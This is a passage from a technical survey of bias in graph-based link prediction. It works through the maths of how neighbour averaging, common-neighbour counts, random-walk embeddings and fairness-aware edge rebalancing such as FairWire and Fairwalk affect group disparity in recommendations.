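The second-to-last row assumes bell-shaped variation, and the last row assumes groups of 70 and 30. The table leaves out the spread that arises because people in the same group have different shares of between-group neighbours, but this changes the figures only slightly. The effect is larger if friends resemble each other in ways unrelated to the sensitive attribute, because their individual differences then cancel out less and the spread falls by less.

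Kose and Shen's 2022 analysis bounds the correlation in the last row. Their bound contains the distance between group means and a multiplier similar to Li and colleagues', but it divides both by the standard deviation of the averaged embeddings. Averaging can therefore raise the correlation while lowering the distance.

The same arithmetic is useful in node classification, where a model sorts nodes into classes, such as the subjects of scientific articles. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, study this effect in the contextual stochastic block model. This model generates random graphs in which a same-class pair has an edge with probability p, a mixed pair has one with probability q, and each class has its own bell-shaped distribution of features. With two classes of about equal size, averaging multiplies the distance between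 their means by (p − q)/(p + q), which is 1 − x₀ − x₁ for this graph, and divides the variance by about the average degree D. If the graph is dense enough and p is clearly larger than q, classes that a straight line could not separate before become separable, and the distance required between their means falls by a factor of about √D.

This effect is useful for predicting article subjects, but when the classes are genders or ethnic groups, it makes the sensitive attribute easier to recover from the embeddings.

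Baranwal and colleagues also find cases in which averaging hurts classification. In simulations with widely separated classes, the error with averaging rose above the error without it as q approached p. They then added random edges between classes to three real networks, including Cora, without changing the features. Averaging generally lowered the error at first but could raise it once enough edges had been added. When the class is a sensitive attribute, this loss of accuracy is useful because mixed neighbourhoods make a person's group harder to infer.

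### When averaging strengthens the signal

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, turn this comparison into a test. In their random-graph model, averaging increases bias if the square of the multiplier times the number of neighbours exceeds 1. They measure bias by an upper bound on how much information the features carry about the sensitive attribute. The example above passes the test easily, since 0.52² × 10 = 2.7. More homophily is necessary when people have fewer neighbours:

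| Neighbours per person | Multiplier at which the effects cancel | Within-group share of neighbours, with equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 66% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 55% |

Jiang and colleagues show that homophily does not always amplify bias, contrary to a common belief. In the three networks they examine, between 72% and 95% of edges are within-group, although these raw shares partly reflect group sizes. They also conclude that bias grows with network size, but this depends on holding edge density fixed, which means that doubling the number of people doubles each person's ties. People do not gain friends at that rate as a platform grows, and if the number of ties per person stays the same, the result of the test does not change.

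The average number of neighbours can also be misleading. In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues show that the variance within groups is multiplied by the average of 1/degree, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average degree. If half the people have two neighbours and half have eighteen, the average degree is still ten, but the average of 1/degree is 0.28 instead of 0.10. The standard deviation then falls to 0.53, by almost exactly the same proportion as the distance between means, so the groups become no easier to tell apart. Uneven degrees are normal in social networks, so the example with ten neighbours each probably overstates the effect for many of them.

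Lin and colleagues treat the shrinking spread as amplification in itself. They define bias as 1 divided by the average squared distance between a node and the centre of its group, and they claim that averaging doesn't move the centres. That is true only if no edges run between the groups, but their analysis assumes a random graph in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. Averaging on such a graph would bring the two centres almost together, so their measure of bias would rise even as the groups became nearly impossible to distinguish.

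Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a two-layer graph neural network and an ordinary neural network of the same size, with no aggregation, on Pokec-z, a dataset from the social network Pokec. Both models learned to predict a label other than the sensitive attribute, and neither received that attribute as input. They then froze each model's first layer and trained a simple classifier to guess people's groups from its output. The classifier put everyone in the majority group when it used the ordinary network's output. It did much better with the graph network's output on people whose neighbours mostly belonged to the minority, because aggregation had supplied the group information. However, the models were trained to label people, so the experiment does not measure how much of that information would reach link scores.

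### How weights can restore the gap

The dot product used for link scores depends on the actual distance between means, not on the ratio of that distance to the spread. Averaging alone would usually lower ΔSP, but the layer then multiplies the embeddings by its weights, which can enlarge them again.

Suppose the two groups in the ten-neighbour example are equal in size and the multiplier is still 0.52. The difference in raw score between same-group and mixed pairs is half the squared distance between the means, so it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.14 after averaging. If the weights then stretch the embeddings by √10, which restores the original spread within groups, the difference rises to 1.37, almost three times what it was before the layer.

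Training may produce those weights because large weights often help the embeddings differ enough to give both high and low scores. In a homophilous network, stretching the embeddings along the direction that separates the groups raises the scores of most true edges and lowers those of many non-edges.

Li and colleagues account for this in Corollary 4.1, which extends the bound to a whole layer by multiplying the right-hand side of Theorem 4.1 by the square of the largest stretch the weights can produce. In the example that square is 10, the factor between 0.14 and 1.37. Their guarantee that a better edge balance tightens the bound therefore assumes fixed weights. Retraining the model after changing the edges also changes the weights, and the theorem does not determine whether the score gap then grows or shrinks.

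### More layers

*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes correlations with the sensitive attribute as building up from layer to layer. They can build up over the first few layers but not indefinitely. In *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) separate two effects of repeated averaging. "Mixing" brings the classes together, and "denoising" makes members of the same class more alike. Mixing continues at a constant rate, because each round multiplies the distance between class means by (p − q)/(p + q). Denoising depends on reaching nodes whose features are not yet in the average, and these soon run out. The variance can never fall below the original variance divided by the number of nodes.

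In the 100-node graph, the distance between means falls from 1 to 0.52, 0.27, 0.14 and 0.08 over four rounds, while the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.10. By the fourth round the distance is less than one standard deviation, so the groups are harder to tell apart than at the start. In larger networks the turning point comes only slightly later. Wu and colleagues estimate that averaging stops reducing noise at about eight layers for a million nodes. Many widely used graph neural networks have no more than four layers, so they can easily be in the range where averaging strengthens the group signal.

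The relevant depth is the number of averaging steps. *Effects of Graph Convolutions in Multi-layer Networks* (2022) reports similar classification results wherever these steps are placed among the layers, as long as their number is the same. Some designs blend each node's original embedding back in after every averaging step. Wu and colleagues find that this slows both mixing and denoising, so the groups stay distinct through more layers, but each step removes less of the variation within them.

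## The edge balance that minimises the bound on bias

Averaging neighbours removes the gap between group means when the multiplier is zero, and more than one edge balance makes it zero. In a 2022 paper, the engineers O. Deniz Kose and Yanning Shen favour an equal split, in which every person has as many neighbours in the other group as in their own. *FairWire*, also by Kose and Shen, favours uniform mixing, in which neighbours come from each group in proportion to its size. The two targets are the same for two groups of equal size but can differ widely otherwise.

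### The equal split

The 2022 theorem by Kose and Shen covers two groups and layers that average neighbours. For each entry of the averaged embeddings, let ρ be its correlation with group membership. The theorem bounds the sum of the absolute correlations:

$$\lVert\rho\rVert_1 \le \lVert c\rVert_1\big(\lVert\mu_0-\mu_1\rVert_1\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2) + 2N\Delta\big)$$

The subscript 1 denotes the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. N is the number of nodes, μ₀ and μ₁ are the group means before averaging, and Δ is the largest difference between any entry of an embedding and its group's mean. The vector c has one value for each embedding entry, √(|S₀||S₁|)/(Nσ), where |S₀| and |S₁| are the group sizes and σ is the standard deviation of that embedding entry after averaging.

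The edges enter through two terms:

$$\gamma_1 = \left|1 - \frac{|S_0^\chi|}{|S_0|} - \frac{|S_1^\chi|}{|S_1|}\right|, \qquad \gamma_2 = \big|1 - 2\min(x_0, x_1)\big|$$

Here |S₀^χ| and |S₁^χ| are the numbers of people in each group with at least one between-group edge, and x₀ and x₁ are the average shares of neighbours in the other group. Both γ₁ and γ₂ estimate the multiplier 1 − x₀ − x₁. The first equals one of Li and colleagues' coefficients, and the second uses the smaller of the two average shares for both groups.

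The published theorem uses the largest share in each group, where this formula uses the average. The proof uses averages, and the version with largest shares is false. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In each group, 50 people have no ties to the other group, 49 have a tenth of their ties there, and one has half. Both γ₁ and the published γ₂ are then zero. If everyone in a group starts with the same embedding, Δ is also zero, and the theorem would rule out any correlation. But the average share is only 0.054, so averaging the embeddings preserves 89% of the gap between the groups. Using average shares in the formula gives the correct value, γ₂ = 0.89.

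γ₂ is zero if everyone has equally many neighbours in each group. This equal split does make the multiplier zero, because both average shares are one half. It also fixes the number of edges of each kind. Every between-group edge has one end in each group and every within-group edge has two ends in the same group, so each group needs half as many within-group edges as there are between-group edges. With 500 edges, that means 125 inside each group and 250 between them.

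Equal numbers of edges within and between groups do not guarantee a multiplier of zero. If the 100-node graph had 215 edges inside the larger group, 35 inside the smaller and 250 between the two, it would have 250 edges of each kind, but the multiplier would be −0.15.

The equal split is also hard to achieve when one group is small. It requires both groups to have the same total number of edge ends, so in a network with a 10% minority, minority members need nine times as many ties on average as majority members.

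The equal split does not minimise the bound it comes from. If everyone has a neighbour in the other group, γ₁ is |1 − 1 − 1| = 1, the largest value it can take. Both terms are zero only if half of each group has ties only to its own group and the other half has ties only to the other group, which would be a poor model of integration. The equal split is a sensible target because it makes the multiplier itself zero, but the bound gives no further reason to choose it.

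In a real network, the bound can be far from the true multiplier. UCSD34 is a Facebook friendship network with gender as the sensitive attribute. Kose and Shen count 56,776 within-group edges and 51,607 between-group edges, which give an assortativity coefficient of only 0.02, so the true multiplier is probably close to zero. But about 95% of members have at least one friend of the other gender, so γ₁ is 0.91, which would allow averaging to preserve nearly all of the gap. A link predictor trained on this network with no fairness correction had a ΔSP of 0.5%.

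The bound is more informative for Pokec-z with region as the sensitive attribute. Pokec-z has 39,370 edges within regions and 1,730 between them. γ₁ is 0.66 and γ₂ is 0.90, so the multiplier lies between those values. Adding between-group edges would lower both terms here. In UCSD34, by contrast, one way to lower γ₁ is to remove people who have friends of the other gender. Kose and Shen recognise that this is counterproductive and point out that γ₁ appears in the bound, not in the exact correlation.

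*Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (Kose, Mateos and Shen, 2025) still uses the 2022 bound to choose which edges to remove from a trained model's data. It renames γ₁ and γ₂ as α₁ and α₂, which *FairWire* uses for other quantities.

### What FairWire measures

The *FairWire* analysis allows any number of groups, K, and bounds ΔSP instead of a correlation. Kose and Shen represent the network as a matrix Ã whose entry Ã_ij is the probability of an edge between nodes i and j. An observed network is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

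For a group k with |S_k| members, the analysis uses three totals:

- p_k^ω is the sum of Ã_ij over all i and j in the group.
- p_k^χ is the sum over all i in the group and j outside it.
- T is the sum over all i and j in the network.

The sum for p_k^ω includes both Ã_ij and Ã_ji, so it counts each within-group edge twice. p_k^χ counts each of the group's between-group edges once. T counts every edge twice, so it is 1,000 for a network with 500 edges.

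The two bias terms are

$$\alpha_1 = \left|\frac{p_k^\omega}{|S_k|} - \frac{p_k^\chi}{N-|S_k|}\right|, \qquad \alpha_2 = \left|\frac{T - p_k^\omega - 2p_k^\chi}{N-|S_k|} - \frac{p_k^\chi}{|S_k|}\right|$$

The first fraction in α₁ is the average number of group-k neighbours that a member of group k has, and the second is the average number that a node outside group k has. The fractions in α₂ are the same averages for neighbours who do not belong to group k. In the 100-node graph, a member of the larger group has on average 8.57 neighbours from that group and a member of the smaller group has 3.33, so α₁ for the larger group is 5.24.

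### From neighbour counts to ΔSP

The layers that Kose and Shen analyse add up neighbours' values instead of averaging them. If c_j = Wh_j is node j's embedding after weighting, the sum for node i is z_i = Σ_j Ã_ij c_j, and the nonlinearity follows. The analysis makes three assumptions:

- **A1:** No entry of any c_j is larger than some number δ in absolute value.
- **A2:** Everyone is at least as densely linked to their own group as to the rest of the network. If d_i^ω and d_i^χ are a person's expected numbers of within-group and between-group neighbours, then d_i^ω/|S_k| ≥ d_i^χ/(N − |S_k|).
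- **A3:** T is much larger than any one person's expected number of between-group neighbours.

Theorem 1 concerns δ_k, the distance between the mean embedding of group k and the mean embedding of everyone else after the layer:

$$\delta_k \le L\Big(\delta\sqrt{F}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2) + 2\sqrt{N}\,\Delta_z\Big)$$

F is the number of entries in each new embedding. L is the largest factor by which the nonlinearity can stretch a difference, which is 1 for ReLU. Δ_z is the largest difference between any entry of any z_i and that entry's average over the whole network.

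Kose and Shen first remove the nonlinearity, which introduces the factor L and the Δ_z term. They then take the remaining difference between two averages of sums and regroup it by neighbour, so that each neighbour j contributes c_j times a weight. The weight is j's expected number of ties to group k divided by |S_k|, minus j's expected number of ties to everyone else divided by N − |S_k|. Next, they separate members of the group from outsiders. If all members have weights of zero or more and all outsiders have weights of zero or less, the worst case is that every c_j is as large as A1 allows. The members' weights then add up to α₁ and the outsiders' weights to −α₂, apart from a possible reversal of sign, which taking absolute values removes.

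A2 and A3 are there only to fix those signs, and A2 does so for members. A2 also makes α₁ = 0 stricter than the formula suggests. Because no weight is negative, the weights can add up to zero only if each is zero, so every member's expected ties must divide in proportion to group sizes. A group whose total balances because some members favour their own group and others avoid it does not satisfy A2.

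Kose and Shen regard the assumptions as natural for most real networks, since most have many more within-group than between-group edges. That is a fair argument about averages, but A2 is much less plausible as a claim about every individual in an observed network, because one person whose friends all belong to other groups violates it.

A3 is supposed to guarantee the sign for outsiders. It isn't needed when there are only two groups, because all outsiders then belong to the other group and A2 applies to them. But A3 doesn't guarantee the sign when there are three or more groups, because a person can have unusually dense ties to one of the other groups however many edges the network has.

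Proposition 1 connects the means to link scores. For scores of the form h_iᵀΣh_j, with no embedding longer than q,

$$\Delta_{SP} \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|S_k|}{N}\,q\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert\,\delta_{\max}$$

where δ_max is the largest δ_k. The fractions |S_k|/N add up to 1, so this is the same form as Li and colleagues' bound for two groups. The preprint has a separate δ_k for each group instead of the largest.

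The preprint's proof weights each group by its share of people, whereas the definition of ΔSP averages over pairs. In the 100-node graph, the average link density inside the groups is 0.140 when weighted by pairs and 0.156 when weighted by people. This difference does not affect the final bound for two groups, but the constant may need to be larger for several groups of unequal size.

Substituting Theorem 1 into Proposition 1 gives the corollary, which has the number 2 in the preprint and 1 in the published paper:

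$$\Delta_{SP} \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|S_k|}{N}\,q\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert\,L\Big(\delta\sqrt{F}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)+2\sqrt{N}\,\Delta_z\Big)$$

For a fixed model, the edge balance affects this expression mainly through α₁ and α₂, so Kose and Shen look for the balance that makes both zero.

### Deriving the optimum

Write n for |S_k|. Setting α₁ to zero gives

$$\frac{p_k^\omega}{p_k^\chi} = \frac{n}{N-n}$$

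Setting α₂ to zero gives T − p_k^ω − 2p_k^χ = p_k^χ(N − n)/n. Replacing p_k^ω with p_k^χ n/(N − n) and solving for T gives

$$T = p_k^\chi\left(\frac{n}{N-n} + 2 + \frac{N-n}{n}\right) = p_k^\chi\,\frac{N^2}{n(N-n)}$$

so the optimum is

$$p_k^\chi = \frac{T}{N^2}\,n(N-n), \qquad p_k^\omega = \frac{T}{N^2}\,n^2$$

T/N² is the average edge probability over all N² ordered pairs. Mixing is uniform because the n² ordered pairs inside the group and the n(N − n) from the group to everyone else both have this same average probability.

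For the 100-node graph, T/N² is 0.1. The optimal p^ω is 490 for the larger group, or 245 edges, and 90 for the smaller group, or 45 edges. That leaves 210 edges between the groups. The earlier baseline of 244, 44 and 212 edges differs slightly because it excludes pairs of a person with themselves, while N² includes them.

The ratio condition for the larger group is 70/30, or 2.33. Because edges inside a group are counted twice, the correct ratio of edges is half that, 245 inside the group to 210 between groups. Reading the condition as 2.33 edges inside for each edge between is an easy mistake. Someone who made it for both groups would aim for about 310 edges inside the larger group, 57 inside the smaller and 133 between them, and the multiplier for averaging would be 0.29 instead of zero.

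With two groups, α₁ = 0 for both is enough. Every neighbour outside group 0 is in group 1, and vice versa, so α₂ for one group is the same quantity as α₁ for the other.

With three groups it is not enough. Suppose there are three groups of ten people:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges to group 1 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Edges to group 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Edges to group 3 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
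| Average degree | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| α₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α₂ | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Members of group 3 and everyone else both have two group-3 neighbours on average, so α₁ is zero. But members of group 3 have only four neighbours outside the group, compared with ten for everyone else. The α₁ condition controls how each group's ties divide between insiders and outsiders, and the α₂ condition also requires every group to have the same number of ties per person. Kose and Shen's training penalty targets only α₁, to keep the calculation manageable on large graphs, although their test networks have between six and ten groups.

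With four or more groups, a network can be segregated even when α₁ = α₂ = 0. Suppose there are four groups of 25 people, with an edge probability of 0.1 within each group. Groups 1 and 2 link to each other with probability 0.3, as do groups 3 and 4, but no edges connect the first pair of groups to the second. Everyone still has on average 2.5 neighbours in their own group and 7.5 outside it, exactly as under uniform mixing, so both terms are zero for all four groups.

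A2 and A3 both hold in this example, since T is 1,000 and no member's expected number of between-group neighbours exceeds 7.5. The sign conditions in the proof still fail, because members of group 2 are much more densely linked to group 1 than to the rest of the network. If c_j is 1 in groups 1 and 2 and −1 in groups 3 and 4, summing c_j over a member's neighbours gives 10 in groups 1 and 2 and −10 in groups 3 and 4. The mean sum in group 1 then differs by 13.3 from the mean across all other members. *FairWire*'s claim to cover attributes with many values therefore needs a stronger assumption than A3.

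### Sums, averages and degree

The table compares the two targets on the 100-node graph.

| | Edges inside larger / inside smaller / between | Average degree, larger / smaller | Multiplier for averaging | FairWire's α₁, either group | ΔSP of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 300 / 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 0.52 | 5.24 | 0.09 |
| Uniform mixing | 245 / 45 / 210 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
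| Equal split | 125 / 125 / 250 | 7.1 / 16.7 | 0 | 4.76 | 0.03 |

The multiplier for averaging and the assortativity coefficient are both zero under either target. But by FairWire's measure, the equal split is hardly better than the original graph.

Adding up neighbours' embeddings differs from averaging them because the sum depends on degree, the number of ties a person has. Suppose everyone starts with the same embedding, 1. Averaging leaves everyone at 1. Adding gives each person their number of ties, which under the equal split is 7.1 on average in the larger group and 16.7 in the smaller. This creates a gap of 9.5 between the group averages, equal to α₁ + α₂, even though the groups started with identical embeddings.

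If the larger group instead starts at 1 and the smaller at −1, adding up neighbours in the original graph produces a gap of 10.5. Under the equal split, each node's neighbours cancel out and the gap is zero. FairWire's terms are worst cases over all starting embeddings, so they can't distinguish a network that separates the groups only by degree from one that preserves a difference between their features.

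The better target therefore depends on whether the model averages or sums neighbours' contributions. Averaging makes a person's number of ties irrelevant, so the groups can have any degrees as long as the average shares x₀ and x₁ add up to 1. Summing also requires equal degrees. The graph convolutional network that Kose and Shen use in their experiments falls between the two. Its standard form divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, so the number of ties affects the result less than in a plain sum, but still affects it.

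Uniform mixing is the safer target if the model is unknown, since it works whether the model sums or averages. A perfect predictor also has no gap under uniform mixing, whereas under the equal split it would favour mixed pairs, which have a density of 0.119 compared with 0.088 for same-group pairs.

The size of α₁ is less useful than the edge balance at which it is zero, because the size also depends on the number of edges. Removing half of all edges at random would halve α₁ in the 100-node graph without changing the edge balance. A network with no edges has α₁ = α₂ = 0. The terms are useful for comparing ways of arranging a fixed number of edges, but a sparse network with a low α₁ is not necessarily better mixed than a dense one with a high α₁.

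### The error term in Theorem 1

Setting α₁ and α₂ to zero removes only part of the FairWire bound. The remaining term, 2√N·Δ_z, is large on its own.

By definition, no entry of any z_i is more than Δ_z from that entry's average over the network. The nonlinearity can increase this difference by at most a factor of L, so after the layer, each entry of any group's mean is within LΔ_z of a value common to all groups. The means of two groups can therefore differ by at most 2LΔ_z in each entry, and the difference between them has length at most 2L√F·Δ_z, where F is the number of entries. The theorem's error term, 2L√N·Δ_z, is at least as large whenever the network has at least as many nodes as the embeddings have entries. This condition holds for Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, because the longest embeddings Kose and Shen tried had 512 entries.

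The inequality in Theorem 1 would therefore be true for such networks even without α₁ and α₂, so it cannot establish that lowering them narrows the gap between groups. Replacing √N with √F would not help, because the error term would then equal the limit that applies to every network.

Δ_z measures distance from the average over everyone, so it already includes the gap that the theorem is meant to limit. The error terms of Li and colleagues and of the 2022 theorem measure distance from each group's own mean, so they are zero if the members of each group are identical.

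A simpler version of the argument for uniform mixing still holds if the layer has no nonlinearity, because the proof doesn't need the error term. In that case, the gap between two groups that satisfy A2 is at most δ√F(α₁ + α₂), and uniform mixing reduces it to zero. A similar guarantee for layers with ReLU would need a different proof, because equal means before ReLU do not ensure equal means after it. For example, if half of one group is at −1 and half at 1, while all of another group is at 0, both means are 0 before ReLU but 0.5 and 0 afterwards.

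Proposition 1, like Li and colleagues' version, covers only raw scores, so the squashing function can reopen a gap in the same way.

### Features that reveal the group

A person's own features, as well as their edges, carry information about their group if the layer counts each node as its own neighbour. In the 100-node graph under uniform mixing, where each person has ten ties, the multiplier would then be 1/11 instead of zero. If the layer sums neighbours' features instead of averaging them, the person's own contribution preserves the whole original gap.

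Kose and colleagues provide evidence that features can strongly affect bias even when the edges stay the same. They studied models that sort people into two classes, and measured bias by ΔSP, the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. They adjusted each trained model's weights to approximate a model trained without the features most correlated with the sensitive attribute. On the Credit Defaulter benchmark network, removing one such feature reduced ΔSP from 21.2% to 16.1%, and removing five reduced it to 11.0%. When they removed five random features instead, ΔSP was 22.3%. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.8% when they removed the five most correlated features.

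These experiments concern classification, so their percentages don't apply to link prediction. But the mechanism should, because a link predictor can also use any feature that correlates with group membership.

Kose and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that averaging neighbours does not change features' correlation with the sensitive attribute because averaging is a linear operation. In the earlier example with ten neighbours each, averaging raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.60. Under uniform mixing without self-links, it would have lowered the expected correlation to about zero. The effect of a revealing feature therefore depends on the edge balance, and analysing either alone can miss bias from the other.

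## How neighbour counts, random walks and ranked lists inherit the imbalance

Even link predictors without a neural network can favour same-group pairs. One of the simplest scores a pair of people by their number of common neighbours, the people with ties to both. It uses no personal features or trained weights, so any difference between groups in its scores comes from the edges alone.

### Counting common neighbours

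Suppose a network has 50 women and 50 men. Two people of the same gender have an edge with probability 0.16, and a woman and a man have one with probability 0.04. Each person then has about eight edges within their gender and two outside it.

For any two women, any other given woman knows both with probability 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256, and any given man knows both with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Over 50 women and 50 men, that gives 1.28 + 0.08 = 1.36 expected common neighbours. For a woman and a man, any third person shares a gender with exactly one of them, so the probability of knowing both is 0.16 × 0.04 = 0.0064, and 100 people give 0.64. These sums count the pair among their own possible neighbours. Leaving them out gives 1.31 and 0.63.

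If two groups each have n people, with density p within groups and q between them, two people in the same group are expected to share n(p² + q²) neighbours, and two people in different groups are expected to share 2npq. *Massively Parallel Algorithms for the Stochastic Block Model* (2023) uses the same formulas to find hidden groups, placing two nodes together if their number of shared neighbours exceeds a threshold.

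The difference between the two counts is n(p − q)², which is never negative. If the densities were swapped, to 0.04 within genders and 0.16 between them, the expected counts would still be 1.36 and 0.64. A common-neighbours recommender would therefore favour same-gender pairs even in a network where most ties join a woman and a man. Averaging neighbours' embeddings has the same effect in a bipartite graph.

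In this kind of random graph, edges form independently once the groups are fixed. Two people's common neighbours therefore help predict whether the two have a tie only by indicating which groups they belong to. Sarkar, Chakrabarti and Bickel (2015) point out in *The Consistency of Common Neighbors for Link Prediction in Stochastic Blockmodels* that the best recommendation in such a graph is someone from the person's own group. In real networks, people also introduce their friends to each other, so the count has some value beyond identifying groups.

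### From average scores to short lists

The average same-gender pair has 2.1 times as many common neighbours as the average mixed pair. That is well below the density ratio of 4, so the method's average scores look less one-sided than the network. However, a recommender shows people only the top of a ranking, so the average over all pairs doesn't describe what they see.

The table gives the share of pairs that pass each cut-off. The shares are based on a Poisson approximation of the counts, which is standard for the number of rare independent events. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (2025) gives the exact distribution as a sum of two binomial variables, which makes the ratios at the higher cut-offs slightly smaller. The last two columns count only the people a person has no tie to yet, about 41 of the same gender and 48 of the other.

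| Common neighbours required | Same-gender pairs selected | Mixed pairs selected | Ratio | ΔSP | Names per person | Same-gender share of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 74% | 47% | 1.6 | 0.27 | 53 | 57% |
| 2 or more | 39% | 14% | 2.9 | 0.26 | 23 | 71% |
| 3 or more | 16% | 2.7% | 5.8 | 0.13 | 7.8 | 83% |
| 4 or more | 4.9% | 0.4% | 12 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 91% |

People's existing ties are 80% same-gender. A list of 23 names is more mixed than that, and a list of two is more one-sided.

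As the cut-off gets stricter, ΔSP falls from 0.27 to 0.04 while the ratio rises from 1.6 to 12. ΔSP falls because it is the difference between two rates, and a strict cut-off makes both rates small. Judging these lists by ΔSP alone would therefore make the shortest seem the fairest.

The magnification is easiest to see in a large, sparse network. With 10,000 people who still have eight ties inside their group and two outside, the expected number of common neighbours is 0.0136 for a same-group pair and 0.0064 for a cross-group pair. The chance of at least k common neighbours is then close to λᵏ/k!, where λ is the expected number, so each additional neighbour required multiplies the ratio of same-group to cross-group chances by about 2.1. The ratio is 2.1 for at least one common neighbour, 4.5 for at least two and 9.6 for at least three.

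Some recommenders apply a cut-off before ranking. The simulation in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021), for example, considers only unlinked pairs at distance two, meaning those with at least one common neighbour.

Cut-offs can magnify differences in other scores too, including those of neural networks. Suppose scores are bell-shaped and the same-group average is half a standard deviation above the mixed average. A cut-off two standard deviations above the mixed average selects same-group pairs 2.9 times as often as mixed pairs, and a cut-off three standard deviations above it selects them 4.6 times as often.

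Very dense networks are the extreme case. With 10,000 people and the original densities of 0.16 and 0.04, same-group pairs have 136 common neighbours on average and mixed pairs have 64, with standard deviations of only about 12 and 8. A cut-off at 100 would select almost nobody from the other group, even though a fifth of all ties are between the groups. Sarkar and colleagues prove that a suitable cut-off returns exactly a person's own group, with probability approaching 1, if the average number of ties grows faster than √(n log n), where n is now the size of the whole network. For a million people that expression is about 3,700, which is far more friends than most people have.

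In sparser networks the cut-off alone fails, because chance variation in the counts hides the difference between groups. Sarkar and colleagues add a "cleaning" step that keeps only candidates with many ties to the other candidates, which removes the remaining outsiders. They count this as success because they want to find hidden clusters. If the clusters were ethnic groups, the same step would remove the remaining cross-group recommendations.

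### Random-walk embeddings

DeepWalk and node2vec are widely used methods for computing node embeddings from random walks. DeepWalk starts several walks at every node, and each walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at every step. It then trains the embeddings so that each one helps predict which nodes appear within a few steps of its node on the walks. The training method comes from language processing, with walks in place of sentences and nodes in place of words. Node2vec adds two settings that control how readily a walk turns back and how far it explores.

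In the network of 50 women and 50 men, a fifth of each person's ties cross between the genders, so a random walk has a one in five chance of crossing at each step. A walk that starts at a woman is at a woman with probability 0.80 after one step, 0.68 after two and 0.61 after three. The amount by which this probability exceeds one half is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. This is the same multiplier, 1 − x₀ − x₁, as in neighbour averaging, because a walk follows the same edges in the same proportions.

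Over the first five steps, 64% of the people a walk visits have the same gender as its starting point. Same-gender pairs therefore appear close together about 1.8 times as often as mixed pairs. Training raises the dot products of pairs that often appear together relative to those of other pairs, so women's embeddings end up closer to each other than to men's. The effect is weaker over ten steps, where the share is 57%, and stronger when fewer ties link men and women. If only one tie in fifty did, the five-step share would be 94%.

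In a network with unequal groups, random walks spend less time in the smaller group. In the 100-node graph with groups of 70 and 30, a walk leaves the larger group after seven steps on average and the smaller group after three. In the long run, it spends 70% of its steps in the larger group, so fewer of the training examples involve the smaller group.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation approximates the adjacency matrix by a product of much smaller matrices. Each node gets a short embedding, and the dot product of two embeddings approximates the matrix entry for that pair of nodes. The usual tool, singular value decomposition (SVD), breaks the matrix into patterns and keeps the strongest ones.

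For the women and men above, the expected matrix is the sum of two patterns. The first assigns 0.10 to every pair. The second adds 0.06 for same-gender pairs and subtracts 0.06 for mixed pairs, which gives the densities of 0.16 and 0.04. An approximation that keeps only the first pattern treats all pairs alike, while one that keeps both reproduces the full difference in density, a ΔSP of 0.12.

An actual network also contains patterns that arise by chance. In a graph drawn at random with these densities, the gender pattern would have a strength of about 7.4 and the strongest chance patterns about 5.9, according to standard results on random matrices. Gender would therefore still rank second, and any approximation with two or more numbers per person would keep it. It would rank much lower in a network like UCSD34, where gender has little to do with who is friends with whom.

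*Network community detection via neural embeddings* (2023) shows that node2vec, which embeds nodes using random walks, can be analysed as extracting the leading patterns of a matrix. The argument also covers DeepWalk. In principle, node2vec can detect groups down to the limit below which no method could find them from the edges. For two equal groups in a large, sparse random graph, that limit is where the squared multiplier times the average number of ties equals 1. Jiang and colleagues found that neighbour averaging stops strengthening the group signal at the same point.

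### Steering the walk across groups

A walk's steps determine which people appear together, so changing the probabilities of those steps can bring groups closer. *Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) first picks a group at each step, with equal chances for every group among the current person's neighbours, and then picks a random neighbour from that group. In the example, anyone with ties to both genders would then cross to the other gender with probability 0.5 instead of about 0.2. About 13% of people have no tie to the other gender, so their steps would not change.

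Giving each group an equal chance corresponds to the equal split, not to uniform mixing, so walks visit members of a small minority far more often than the group's size would suggest. Rahman and colleagues note that the probabilities could instead match the groups' real proportions.

The Fairwalk paper tested its method on Instagram users in Los Angeles (82,607 people) and London (53,902), treating mutual follows as friendships. A commercial program, Face++, inferred gender and race from profile pictures, so the group labels contain errors. The paper measured bias as the variance in recommendation rates across combinations of groups. Compared with node2vec, Fairwalk reduced this variance by 61% for gender and 68% for race in Los Angeles, and by 91% and 61% in London. Variance exaggerates the change because it squares the differences; in standard deviations, the reductions range from about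 38% to 70%. Recommendation rates fell for same-gender and same-race pairs and rose for mixed pairs.

Precision and recall on hidden friendships were always lower with Fairwalk. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Fairwalk departs from the network's biased growth, but a worse recommender would also score lower. They also tried different cut-offs for the final recommendations and saw no significant differences. This does not rule out magnification of the imbalance, because they had already limited each user's candidates to the 100 most similar people.

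Fairwalk does nothing for a walk deep inside a group, where nobody nearby has an outside tie. Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021), in *CrossWalk*, also steer walks towards the group's edge. For each person u, they run ordinary random walks and record m(u), the share of visited people who belong to other groups. If a person v has neighbours in their own group and in R others, the probability of stepping to u is

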